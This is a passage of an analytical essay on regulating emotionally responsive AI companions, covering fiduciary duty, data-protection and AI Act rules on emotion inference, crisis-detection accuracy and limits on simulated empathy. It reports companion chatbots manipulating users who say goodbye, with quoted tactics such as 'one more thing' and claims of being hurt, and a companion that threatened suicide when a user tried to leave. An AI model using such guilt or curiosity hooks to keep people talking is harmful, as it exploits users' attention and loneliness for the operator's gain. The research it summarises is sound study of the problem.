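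The code also places the duty on the AI system, which can't pay damages, although the code's second principle makes developers and operators liable for harm. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the AI, in reply to the objection that a tool can't be loyal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) would attach it to whoever holds the relevant control. A company that sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in setting them, and a company that controls monitoring would owe care in how it monitors. Lange's approach fits well with Ong's division between developer and operator.

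Erickson acknowledges that fiduciary duty does not now extend to conversational AI, so a chatbot could favour an advertiser over a user without the user knowing. Lange argues for extending it because the developer controls things that matter greatly to users, who come to rely on the developer and can't check what it does. Employers have similar power over their staff without being fiduciaries, so Lange adds the condition that the developer has undertaken to act for the user. In Lange's view, a developer makes that undertaking by designing an assistant that constantly expresses concern for the user's interests, even if the terms of service deny it. A court might disagree, but a companion app whose maker advertises it as caring would be a good test case.

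#### Whether the business model allows it

Loyalty is a stricter standard than avoiding harm. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgement while she has a stake in the outcome. Lange applies this to chatbots by looking at what companies measure. A company that uses signals of real benefit to users has no conflict of interest. One that relies on satisfaction scores, which are an imperfect substitute, may simply be careless. But a company that measures engagement and ties it to retention or revenue has a conflict, whether or not any user suffers.

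A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it can't affect her judgement, and if that fails too, stop the activity. To neutralise the conflict, Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the system treats users, adding independent reviews, and recording the company's reasons for each decision. He doubts that this is enough at present, because a chatbot's developer may train the model on the engagement measure itself, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice.

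The problem extends beyond companion apps. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), so about one user in eighteen pays. OpenAI now sells advertising too, and *CHO-Bench* (2026) describes how ChatGPT uses a conversation's context to rank the advertisements it might show.

Erickson would have an agent disclose its conflicts of interest, eliminate them or refuse to answer. If a lender had paid the platform, for example, the agent would say so before discussing loans. Disclosure works reasonably well there because the user can compare loans, but it works less well when the conflict affects the warmth of every reply. Critics of fiduciary duties for online platforms, notably the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, have objected that the conflict is built into the business, that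 courts couldn't enforce the duty at such scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange answers by restricting the duty to assistants that people come to rely on over time, and by proposing it alongside regulation. This addresses the concern about displacing regulation better than the concern that the conflict is built into the business.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

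When a user says goodbye to an AI companion, she has said she wants to leave, but a company that earns money from her attention has a reason to keep her talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied these farewells using conversation records, an audit of six apps and three experiments. It provides unusually direct evidence of what companies do when their interests and their users' diverge.

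The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The rate exceeded half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

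#### The audit

For the audit, the language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell, and the researchers recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
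| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The chatbots also implied that leaving would hurt them, pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

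Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. But one app can't show which of these features explains its behavior. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well either, since Chai carried advertisements and manipulated users less often than Replika, which carried none. Apps that sell subscriptions also profit when users stay attached.

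#### The experiments

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. That is about 16 times as many messages, which the paper reports as "up to 14×" more. The ratio is large partly because people sent so few messages after the neutral goodbye, and the tactic added only 82 seconds. People also stayed longer after the other four tactics, with averages between 42 and 63 seconds.

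Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained much of the extra writing after the other manipulative messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant, told that Jessie feared being alone, offered reassurance before leaving.

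Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared chats of five and fifteen minutes. The curiosity message worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

#### The cost to the company

The last experiment measured several signs of lost trust. Its 1,137 participants read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated their reactions out of 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 after it described grabbing the user's arm. Those last two messages also made people much more inclined to warn others about the app. After the "one more thing" message, the intention to quit averaged 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye.

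So the tactic that kept people longest did the company no measurable harm. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but evidently not by enough to make them want to leave. If real users react the same way, companies will lose customers over clumsy manipulation but not over the effective kind. De Freitas told Karpas, for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), that regulators may want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. Consumer law already has tests for unfair practices, though legislators didn't write them to cover how an AI responds to a goodbye. A later finding offers some hope. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

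The participants were paid and had known Jessie for only minutes, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in long relationships. The researchers also don't know whether the apps' developers wrote the tactics deliberately or the models learned them in training. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman who had decided to delete her companion after an exam said the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another's companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. The sample is far too small to show how common such experiences are, but the interviews suggest that guilt may matter after months with a companion, even though it had no measurable effect in a 15-minute chat.

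A company that makes money from engagement or advertising can probably be loyal to its users only if it keeps what it infers about their emotions out of the parts of the business that earn that money. It could sell advertisements based on a user's question about running shoes but never on the user's mood, and it could stop training its model on the length of conversations. Switching from advertising to subscriptions would not be enough.

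### Loneliness at 11 p.m.

Suppose a man writes to his companion app at 11 p.m. that everyone else seems to have plans this weekend, and the system infers that he is lonely. The system could be wrong, since he may be delighted to have the weekend to himself. The operator's next step determines who benefits from the inference, who is harmed if it is mistaken, and whether the man would agree to that step if someone explained it plainly.

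The app could make a **crisis referral** by showing him the number of a helpline. He is the main beneficiary, though the operator may also gain some protection against lawsuits. An unnecessary number would irritate him for a moment, while a missed sign of suicide risk could lead to his death. It therefore makes sense to show the number even on fairly weak evidence, although for ordinary loneliness a suggestion to ring a friend would suit him better. Greene describes a social media company that goes further and alerts local authorities when it thinks a user is at immediate risk of suicide. A false alarm of that kind could bring police to the door of a man who was merely bored. Most users would probably accept being shown a number, but many would accept a police visit only in an emergency.

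The app could offer him a subscription to a premium companion who is "always there". A sale would certainly benefit the operator, and it might benefit him too. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, thought his companion well worth $40 because talking to it helped his mental health. It helped partly by claiming that it was autistic too and that its family had disliked it for that. A more accurate detector makes things worse for the man here, because he may buy something when he is lonely at 11 p.m. that he would have refused at noon, whereas he would ignore the offer if the app had wrongly inferred that he was lonely. A drafter can ask whether the company would make the same offer, at the same price, to a cheerful user in the afternoon. If it would, it doesn't need the inference. Otherwise it is profiting from his loneliness, which he would be unlikely to agree to.

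**An advertising profile.** The operator could record that he is lonely at night and let advertisers use it. The operator and the advertisers gain, and he gets at most a relevant advertisement. A mistake could stay in the profile for months, because he can't correct a label he has never seen, and an insurer or employer who obtained the profile could do him more harm than any advertiser. The operator might not need a label to target him. *CHO-Bench* describes ranking by the context of a conversation and does not mention mood, but that context could include a conversation about an empty weekend. A rule that bans only stored emotion labels would not cover this, so a code should cover any use of an emotional conversation to choose advertisements. Given the polls, an operator shouldn't assume he would agree to this.

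When he says goodnight, the app may send **a message urging him to stay**, saying it was just about to tell him something. The operator gains a few minutes of engagement while he loses sleep, whether or not he was lonely. Such a message may also be hard to distinguish from kindness. When another of Chen and Hiniker's participants said he felt down, his companion encouraged him to talk, and he felt better. It then pressed him to describe how much better, and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. The initial encouragement plausibly helped him, but the later messages mostly benefited the app's operator. The man who said goodnight has already indicated that he does not agree to stay.

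If his goodnight sounded like a final goodbye, the app should ask whether he is safe. That also delays his leaving, but he might later be glad of it. A code could allow an app to delay a user's leaving only when the goodbye sounds final in this way.

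## Setting rules on detecting emotion, and what data-protection law already requires

The drafter must first decide whether a product needs to detect emotion, because an operator that never infers its users' moods can't sell or leak those inferences or get them wrong. If it does, the drafter must choose which signals the product may use, for what purposes and with what consent, how long the operator may keep the results, and who may see them.

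In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits all of these choices. Since 2018 it has governed almost every organisation that handles information about identifiable people there. An inferred mood counts as such information even when it is wrong, whether the software inferred it from a face or a typed message. The duties fall mostly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a chatbot is usually the operator.

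### Whether to infer emotion at all

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A call centre that wants angry callers to reach a human quickly could analyse everyone's voice, or let any caller press 0. A meditation app could ask the user how she feels. Asking is less intrusive, and she knows what she has revealed. A code could reasonably forbid inferring emotion wherever asking would serve the same purpose.

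Language models complicate this because their replies inevitably depend on the emotional content of a message, so no operator could comply with a rule that its model must never infer emotion. But operators do control what happens outside the reply. The rule could let the model respond to what a user has told it, but forbid the operator to extract, store or share a mood label without a specific, declared purpose. If a user mentions her divorce, the model may respond gently, but nobody may add "recently divorced, low mood" to her profile. The rule also has to cover old conversations, because anyone holding a transcript could run a mood detector on it a year later.

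### What faces and voices reveal

The choice of signals depends partly on which ones work, and scientists disagree about that. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with differing views, published a review of more than 1,000 studies of facial expressions. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. Barrett has said that when people are angry, they scowl less than 30% of the time. They also scowl when concentrating, so a scowl is weak evidence of anger even when the camera classifies it correctly.

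Alan Cowen and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Nature* in 2021. They used a neural network to look for 16 facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that the expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. Cowen later founded Hume AI. The two findings can both be true, since people may well make similar faces at weddings in Brazil and Japan even though one guest's smile is poor evidence that the guest is happy. Most emotion products have to infer an individual's feelings from their face, so Barrett's review is more relevant to them.

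Voice-analysis software can usually detect how agitated a speaker is, but it is worse at detecting whether the feeling is pleasant, so it may confuse a delighted caller with a furious one.

As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, EU legislators justified the AI Act's ban on emotion inference at work and in education partly by citing, in the preamble, the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and her colleagues identified the same failings.

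The dispute affects what a rule on accuracy can sensibly require. When a vendor advertises a detector as 90% accurate, this often means that the detector agreed with human labels on 90% of a set of photographs. The figure then measures how well the detector predicts observers' impressions, which may be wrong. A code should make the vendor state what it compared the output with. If the vendor claims that the product detects feelings, it should compare the output with people's own reports of how they felt. These reports are imperfect too, since people hide and misjudge their moods, but nothing better is available. The vendor should also publish results for people similar to those the operator will use the product on.

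To check for bias, a developer may need to know its test subjects' ethnicity or disabilities, which the GDPR specially protects. The AI Act at first made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A company that sells a text-based mood detector now has less excuse for not testing whether the detector misreads autistic users.

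The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and an inferred emotion may be wrong. An operator can reduce this problem by recording the inference as an inference. If a system misclassifies a calm customer as angry, the record "Voice classified as angry at 14:02, low confidence" may still be accurate, but "angry customer" is false.

### Purposes and lawful bases

Every use of personal data under the GDPR needs a specific purpose and one of six lawful bases. A company that wants to infer emotions will usually rely on the user's consent, on needing the data to perform a contract with the user, or on a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. The contract basis suits a mood diary, where inferring emotions is the service, but would be hard to justify for an assistant that helps with spreadsheets. Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's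 maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had not identified a proper basis.

Budapest Bank tried to rely on the third basis. It used AI to analyse recordings of customer-service calls, including the emotions in the speakers' voices, to help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. In 2022 the Hungarian authority found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also wanted a separate balancing of interests for employees because, unlike customers, they are subordinate to the bank. A call centre that analyses its customers' voices will normally record its staff as well, so a drafter should expect to need a separate justification for each group.

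A purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some uses, and the aim of Ong's bank was too broad to exclude any. "To offer a pause when the user's voice sounds strained during an exercise" excludes selling her a subscription. Training the next model on her conversations is a further purpose, which the operator needs to justify separately. A code can go beyond the GDPR by banning some purposes, such as advertising based on mood, even when the user consents.

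### When a mood counts as health data

The GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including health data, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Health data includes anything that reveals a person's mental-health status, so an inference that a customer is depressed counts even if no doctor made it, while an inference that she is annoyed about a late parcel does not. A graph showing only that a user's mood has been low every evening for six weeks is harder to classify, because it doesn't mention depression but most people who saw it would conclude that the user is depressed.

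The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that they include data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, such as the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. Neither case concerned moods, but the reasoning suggests that a probable inference of depression would count as health data. A cautious code would treat a mood record as health data once it spans several conversations or leads to any health-related response.

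Biometric data is also a special category under the GDPR, but only when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. The Hungarian authority accordingly treated the data Budapest Bank took from people's voices as ordinary personal data. The AI Act's definition has no such condition. The European Commission explains in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that the omission is deliberate, so that the Act can cover systems that analyse people without identifying them. The same voice recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, according to the AI Act's preamble, its definition should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If a court took that to import the condition about identification, many emotion detectors would fall outside the Act.

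### Consent, and what people tell a machine that seems to understand

For health data, explicit consent is the most realistic exception for a commercial chatbot. Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Employees can seldom consent freely to something their employer wants, and users can't consent freely to mood inference if refusing it means losing an app that would work well without it.

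Even a user who gives valid consent on the first day may not anticipate what they will later reveal. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American adults, all ChatGPT users, who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. The researchers left privacy out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Almost all participants (at least 16 of the 21) said they shared more when the chatbot seemed empathic, and some had talked about grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect themselves. A few only typed, because they thought speaking aloud made it easier to get absorbed and reveal something by accident.

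Almost all the participants regarded the machine's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought the machine could not share their feelings or care about them. They confided in it anyway, because it seemed to understand their situation and gave useful help. One found it easier to be frank because there was nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. This is a problem for codes that rely on disclosure, because telling users that the empathy is simulated, as IEEE 7014.1 recommends, may correct their beliefs without making them more careful about what they reveal.

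A few participants also assumed that a chatbot designed to be empathic would protect their data better than an ordinary one. An operator could correct that belief with one plain sentence about who can read the conversations.

The interviews can't show how much difference empathy makes. Cao and colleagues had no comparison group, relied on what people remembered about themselves, and chose only people who had found a chatbot empathic. Their conclusion does fit earlier studies that they cite, in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. (Tess's remark about enjoying surfing the web looks less innocent in that light.)

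A better time to ask for consent is when the operator is about to keep something sensitive. If a user has spent an hour talking about his father's death, the app could ask at the end whether to keep the conversation, and delete it if he doesn't answer. Interrupting him halfway through with a consent form would be tactless, and he would probably click any option just to dismiss it.

### How long to keep the result, and who may see it

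The GDPR lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it, but it sets no fixed period, so a code can be more specific. If a system infers a user's mood to choose a gentler reply, the operator should delete that inference when the conversation ends, because it has no further use. An AI companion might keep records of moods for longer if the user has asked it to and can view, correct and delete the entries. Some new chatbot laws also limit what a companion may store.

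Keeping less data would sometimes make the product better. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study valued a chatbot's empathy when his father died, but found it unwelcome when he later wanted a quick answer in the same chat. Other participants asked for passwords on sensitive conversations and for automatic deletion, and about half wanted to know who could see what they had written. One said he would trust a promise to delete conversations far more if an outside body had verified it. A code could easily require such verification.

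The simplest default is to show an inferred mood only to the user. Where staff need to see one, the code should state their role and reason, and the operator should log each time they look. The GDPR already gives people a right to a copy of their data, which in principle includes the labels a system has attached to them. That right is of little use to someone who doesn't know the labels exist, so an AI companion should have a page that shows the labels.

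The GDPR requires companies to build such protections into the product and to make the more protective setting the default. For a voice assistant, this might mean analysing speech on the phone itself and discarding the recording. Before starting any processing likely to put people at high risk, the controller must also carry out a data-protection impact assessment, which involves describing the processing, judging whether it is necessary and setting out measures against the risks. European regulators list nine warning signs and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A companion app that infers moods often has at least four, since it evaluates people, handles sensitive data, operates at scale and attracts vulnerable users.

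An assessment only helps if someone acts on it. Budapest Bank recognised in its paperwork that its voice analysis was high-risk, but offered no effective remedy. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments, so a code could usefully call for at least a published summary.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The ban on using them at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission says the rules on enforcing it apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission interprets both settings broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, work includes virtual workplaces and recruitment, and education includes admissions and institutions of every level. A shop may use a permitted system on its customers, but must make sure the system doesn't track staff who pass the same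 camera.

The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify, even if the employer means well. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. The employer must have an explicit need for the system, limit how long it is used and on whom, and not reuse the data for anything else. Technology's Legal Edge also interprets the Commission's guidance as allowing emotion recognition in staff training if the results never reach human resources.

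Lawyers disagree about whether the ban extends to inferring intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The ban's text mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unsettled. Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as confirming that intentions are included. The courts may have to decide, and until they do, an employer would be unwise to assume that the ban doesn't cover intentions.

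Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. Examples in the draft guidelines include software that monitors the mood of a concert crowd, a call-centre system that infers customers' anger from their voices, and a smartwatch that tells its wearer how she is feeling. The watch is high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. The Act's classification therefore does not depend on who receives the inference, a question that mattered greatly to Greene, and a code that makes this distinction has to add its own rule. A camera that detects a drowsy driver does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act classes fatigue as a physical state.

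Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt from the high-risk label if they perform only minor tasks, but not if they "profile" people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of them. Inferring someone's mood is nearly always profiling, so few emotion detectors are likely to qualify for the exemption.

The high-risk duties include managing risks, testing and declaring accuracy, keeping logs and providing human oversight. Companies were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the date because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028.

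The duty to tell people about a permitted system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) explains that the duty covers both systems that work live and those that analyse recordings afterwards. The organisation may use a written notice, an icon or an announcement, as long as it is clear and comes no later than a person's first exposure to the system. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* warns that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. The ban therefore still applies to an employer that gives notice.

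For the next year, a call centre in the EU must tell callers that software is analysing their emotions, but doesn't yet have to meet the Act's requirements on how well the software works. A code could require the accuracy evidence now.

### The gap for text

None of these rules on emotion recognition apply to typed text. The European Commission confirms this in the draft guidelines and adds that language-based AI companions are not specifically high-risk, though a companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls might be.

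| System | AI Act's emotion rules | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Companion that infers mood from typed messages | None | Applies; often health data |
| Companion that infers mood from voice or video calls | Must inform users now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Applies; often health data |
| Call-centre software analysing customers' voices | Must inform callers now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Applies; needs a strong justification |
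| The same software analysing employees' voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies; consent rarely valid |
| Smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood | Must inform the wearer now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Applies; often health data |
| Camera that detects a drowsy driver | None | Applies |

Oddly, a watch that infers sadness from a woman's pulse will face the full set of high-risk duties, while an AI companion to which she has typed her troubles every night for a year will face none. Her messages are far better evidence of her state of mind. The legislators were worried about dubious science and covert observation, and it is easier to film someone's face in secret than to get them to confide. But inferring emotions from intimate text, even reliably, can do at least as much harm as unreliable inference from a face.

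Voice assistants are harder to classify under the Act's definition. One design turns speech into text and gives only the text to a language model, which probably keeps it outside the definition. Another feeds the sound directly into the model, so a trembling voice can change the reply without any component producing an emotion label. The definition depends on a system's purpose, and a company could argue that its assistant's purpose was conversation. That argument would be weaker if the company advertised that the assistant "hears how you feel".

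The GDPR closes part of the gap because it applies to text as well as faces. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that a practice the AI Act permits may still be illegal under the GDPR. An employer who ran a mood detector over staff emails would avoid the ban but would still face the objections that defeated Budapest Bank. However, the GDPR relies on balancing tests and assessments that the company carries out first, while a ban makes clear in advance what is prohibited. A code that covers every inference about emotion can close the rest of the gap.

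### Noticing a crisis

Some statutes now require companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm, and a strict rule against inferring emotion would conflict with that requirement. The conflict is partly only apparent, because data minimisation limits data to what a purpose requires, and preventing a death is a legitimate purpose. An operator can check each message for signs of danger without building a history of the user's moods.

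A flag for suicide risk is almost certainly health data, so a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing it under the GDPR. There is an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which a distressed adult usually isn't. The operator therefore needs explicit consent in advance, or a national or EU law that provides for the check. Legislators who require crisis detection should say expressly that operators may process the data it needs. Voice analysis at work or in education raises a further uncertainty, because the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the AI Act's ban could extend to inferring suicidal intentions. The safety exception might cover such a system, but the law should be clear on this point.

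Even a very good detector will mostly be wrong when it flags someone. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
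|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts are correct, or about one in eight. Most are false alarms because the detector wrongly flags 1% of a very large group and correctly flags 90% of a very small one. Improving the sensitivity would hardly help, since even if the detector caught all 1,500 cases, only 13% of its alerts would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and make more than half the alerts correct.

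The calculation also assumes that the 99% applies to each person. If it applied to each message, and the errors were independent, someone who sent 30 harmless messages would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A code that sets a minimum accuracy has to specify whether it applies per person or per message.

Whether one correct alert in eight is acceptable depends on what the alert triggers. That rate is high enough for showing a helpline number but far too low for sending the police. Having staff read every flagged conversation falls somewhere in between, because a stranger would read the private messages of nearly 10,000 people who were flagged by mistake.

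An operator could run a second, more careful automatic check before a person reviews the flagged conversations. If that check had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 1,714 conversations would remain, and roughly seven in ten would involve someone at risk. But the two checks together would miss 285 people at risk instead of 150. It would make sense to show the helpline number after the first check and require the second only for more intrusive steps, so that people missed by the second check would still have seen the number.

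The operator should then keep very little. To check whether the detector works, it needs counts of alerts and some evidence of how often they were wrong. Trained reviewers could provide that evidence by reading a small sample with the names removed, then deleting it. Individual alerts should never enter the user's profile, and the advertising and sales teams should have no access to them. Deletion makes dependence harder to notice, because dependence shows up over weeks rather than in a single message. The operator could instead keep a record of how long and how late someone uses the app, which is much less revealing than a record of what they felt.

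## Setting rules on when and how much empathy an AI may express

Even when a system correctly infers that a user is angry, its code of conduct has to specify whether the system may respond to the anger, how warmly, and what it must never say. Some critics think it should not respond to the anger at all.

### Whether to allow simulated empathy

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, argue that chatbots should not regulate people's emotions. Even when a chatbot identifies an emotion correctly, they object to its usual response, which is to soothe painful emotions and amplify pleasant ones. Painful emotions are useful. Anger makes a woman aware that she thinks something unjust has happened, and it pushes her to act. If her boss passes over the best candidate for promotion because of gender, anger may lead her to write a complaint. A chatbot that calms her down is an "emotional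 pacifier", and the injustice remains. Pleasant emotions can also be mistaken, as when someone is proud of a nephew's maths result without knowing that he cheated.

Friends rely partly on what they know about someone when deciding whether to calm them or encourage their feelings. A person who rarely stands up for herself may need to feel more anger, while an arrogant person may need to feel less pride. Curry and Cercas Curry think that a chatbot can't make this judgement because it doesn't understand the emotion, and that nobody is clearly responsible when it gets it wrong.

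The best reply to Curry and Cercas Curry is that a system can acknowledge an emotion without trying to change it. For example, "That sounds unfair. Do you want to do anything about it?" leaves the user's anger intact. A flat reply isn't neutral either, since someone who mentions a death and receives only a list of funeral directors may well feel worse. A code can also make a company responsible for what its chatbot says. Curry and Cercas Curry themselves accept that validating emotions may help in psychotherapy and education. Their argument still rules out the common practice of judging a chatbot by how much calmer users sound afterwards, because that rewards it for pacifying people who have good reason to be angry.

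#### When simulated empathy deceives

Another objection is that simulated empathy is a lie. Bakir and McStay define deception as misleading others into believing something the deceiver does not believe. Simulated empathy is usually what the philosopher John Danaher calls "superficial state deception", in which a machine signals an inner state that it lacks.

Bakir and McStay don't condemn all deception by AI. When Apple's assistant Siri says "uh-huh", the conversation goes more smoothly and the user loses nothing. People may also enjoy a pretence they understand, as they do at the theatre. The deception becomes unacceptable when, for example, it undermines users' freedom to decide for themselves, leads them to trust the system with tasks beyond its abilities, or exploits people who can't see through it. Bakir and McStay judge a pretence by whether it has real-world consequences or risks confusing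 people about what the AI is or what it produces.

The philosopher Mlonyeni describes an "emotional bubble", in which an AI companion that learns to mirror a user's attitudes gives the user the impression that somebody else shares them. A man who resents his brother, for example, may think someone else agrees with him when the companion has only repeated his resentment back to him. This could happen even if the companion never claimed to feel anything, so honesty about being a machine would not prevent it.

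Knowing that a chatbot can't feel may not protect users much, though a defender of simulated empathy could argue that it involves little deception because most users already know this. Most of the British teenagers in McStay and Bakir's survey did know it. But Bakir and McStay cite research suggesting that people attribute human qualities to machines most readily when they lack other social connections, so the users who consent to the pretence may include many who find it hardest to keep an emotional distance.

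#### Matching feelings to moral status

Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, propose that designers should build AI systems that evoke emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' capacities and moral status, meaning whether and how much they matter for their own sake. This standard doesn't depend on what users believe. A system could evoke too much feeling, for example if a parent spent money on luxury features for a chatbot while her children needed emergency dental care. It could also evoke too little if it were sentient and wanted to live but could only display a box asking whether to delete the program, since most people would click "yes" without a second thought.

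Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a non-sentient machine with an expressive face, a pleasant voice and a label that says "I am not sentient". A user may believe the label and still become attached to the machine. The label would satisfy a rule against deception, but the design would still violate their policy. A code that adopted the policy would therefore have to regulate voices, faces and expressions of affection as well as labels.

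Adults might object that they can decide for themselves what to become attached to. Schwitzgebel and Sebo largely agree, and suggest that the state might let companies sell such products, clearly labeled, to adults but not to children. They also make an exception for fiction, because mourning a video game character can be healthy as long as the player's ordinary attitudes return after the game.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the harder objection that the policy presupposes reasonable confidence about a system's moral standing. Experts don't have that confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that the design should then convey the uncertainty. A model could explain why the question is open, and designers could give a system more features such as faces and voices the more likely it is to matter morally. Having the model explain the question is practical,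 but matching features to moral standing would need an estimate that nobody can make credibly, and the companies that profit from appealing faces would probably supply it. The paper's advice to avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour would be easier to enforce.

These arguments support limits on simulated empathy better than they support banning it, so a code also has to address how much is appropriate.

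### How much empathy

For *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) wrote four system prompts (instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts), each warmer than the last. Suppose a user writes that she missed a university's application deadline by a day, feels sick about it, and wants to know whether she can still apply. A model might answer as follows at each level. For the scores, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered counselling questions under each prompt, and another model rated the empathy of its answers from 1 to 5.

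| Level | What the prompt asks for | Example of a reply | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Accuracy, with no emotional language | "Possibly. Many universities accept late applications if a course has places left. Email the admissions office today." | 3.67 |
| Light | A polite, friendly tone, without going out of its way to give support | "Happy to help! It's quite possible. Many universities accept late applications if a course has places left, so email the admissions office today." | 3.91 |
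| Moderate | Concern in every reply, and validation of the user's feelings | "I understand why you feel sick about this. You may still have a chance, because many universities accept late applications if a course has places left. Email the admissions office today, and I can help you write it." | 4.18 |
| Extreme | Emotional connection above everything else | "Oh, my heart aches for you. You are worth so much more than any deadline, and I'm here for as long as you need me. Be gentle with yourself tonight. When you feel ready, we could think about writing to the university." | 4.73 |

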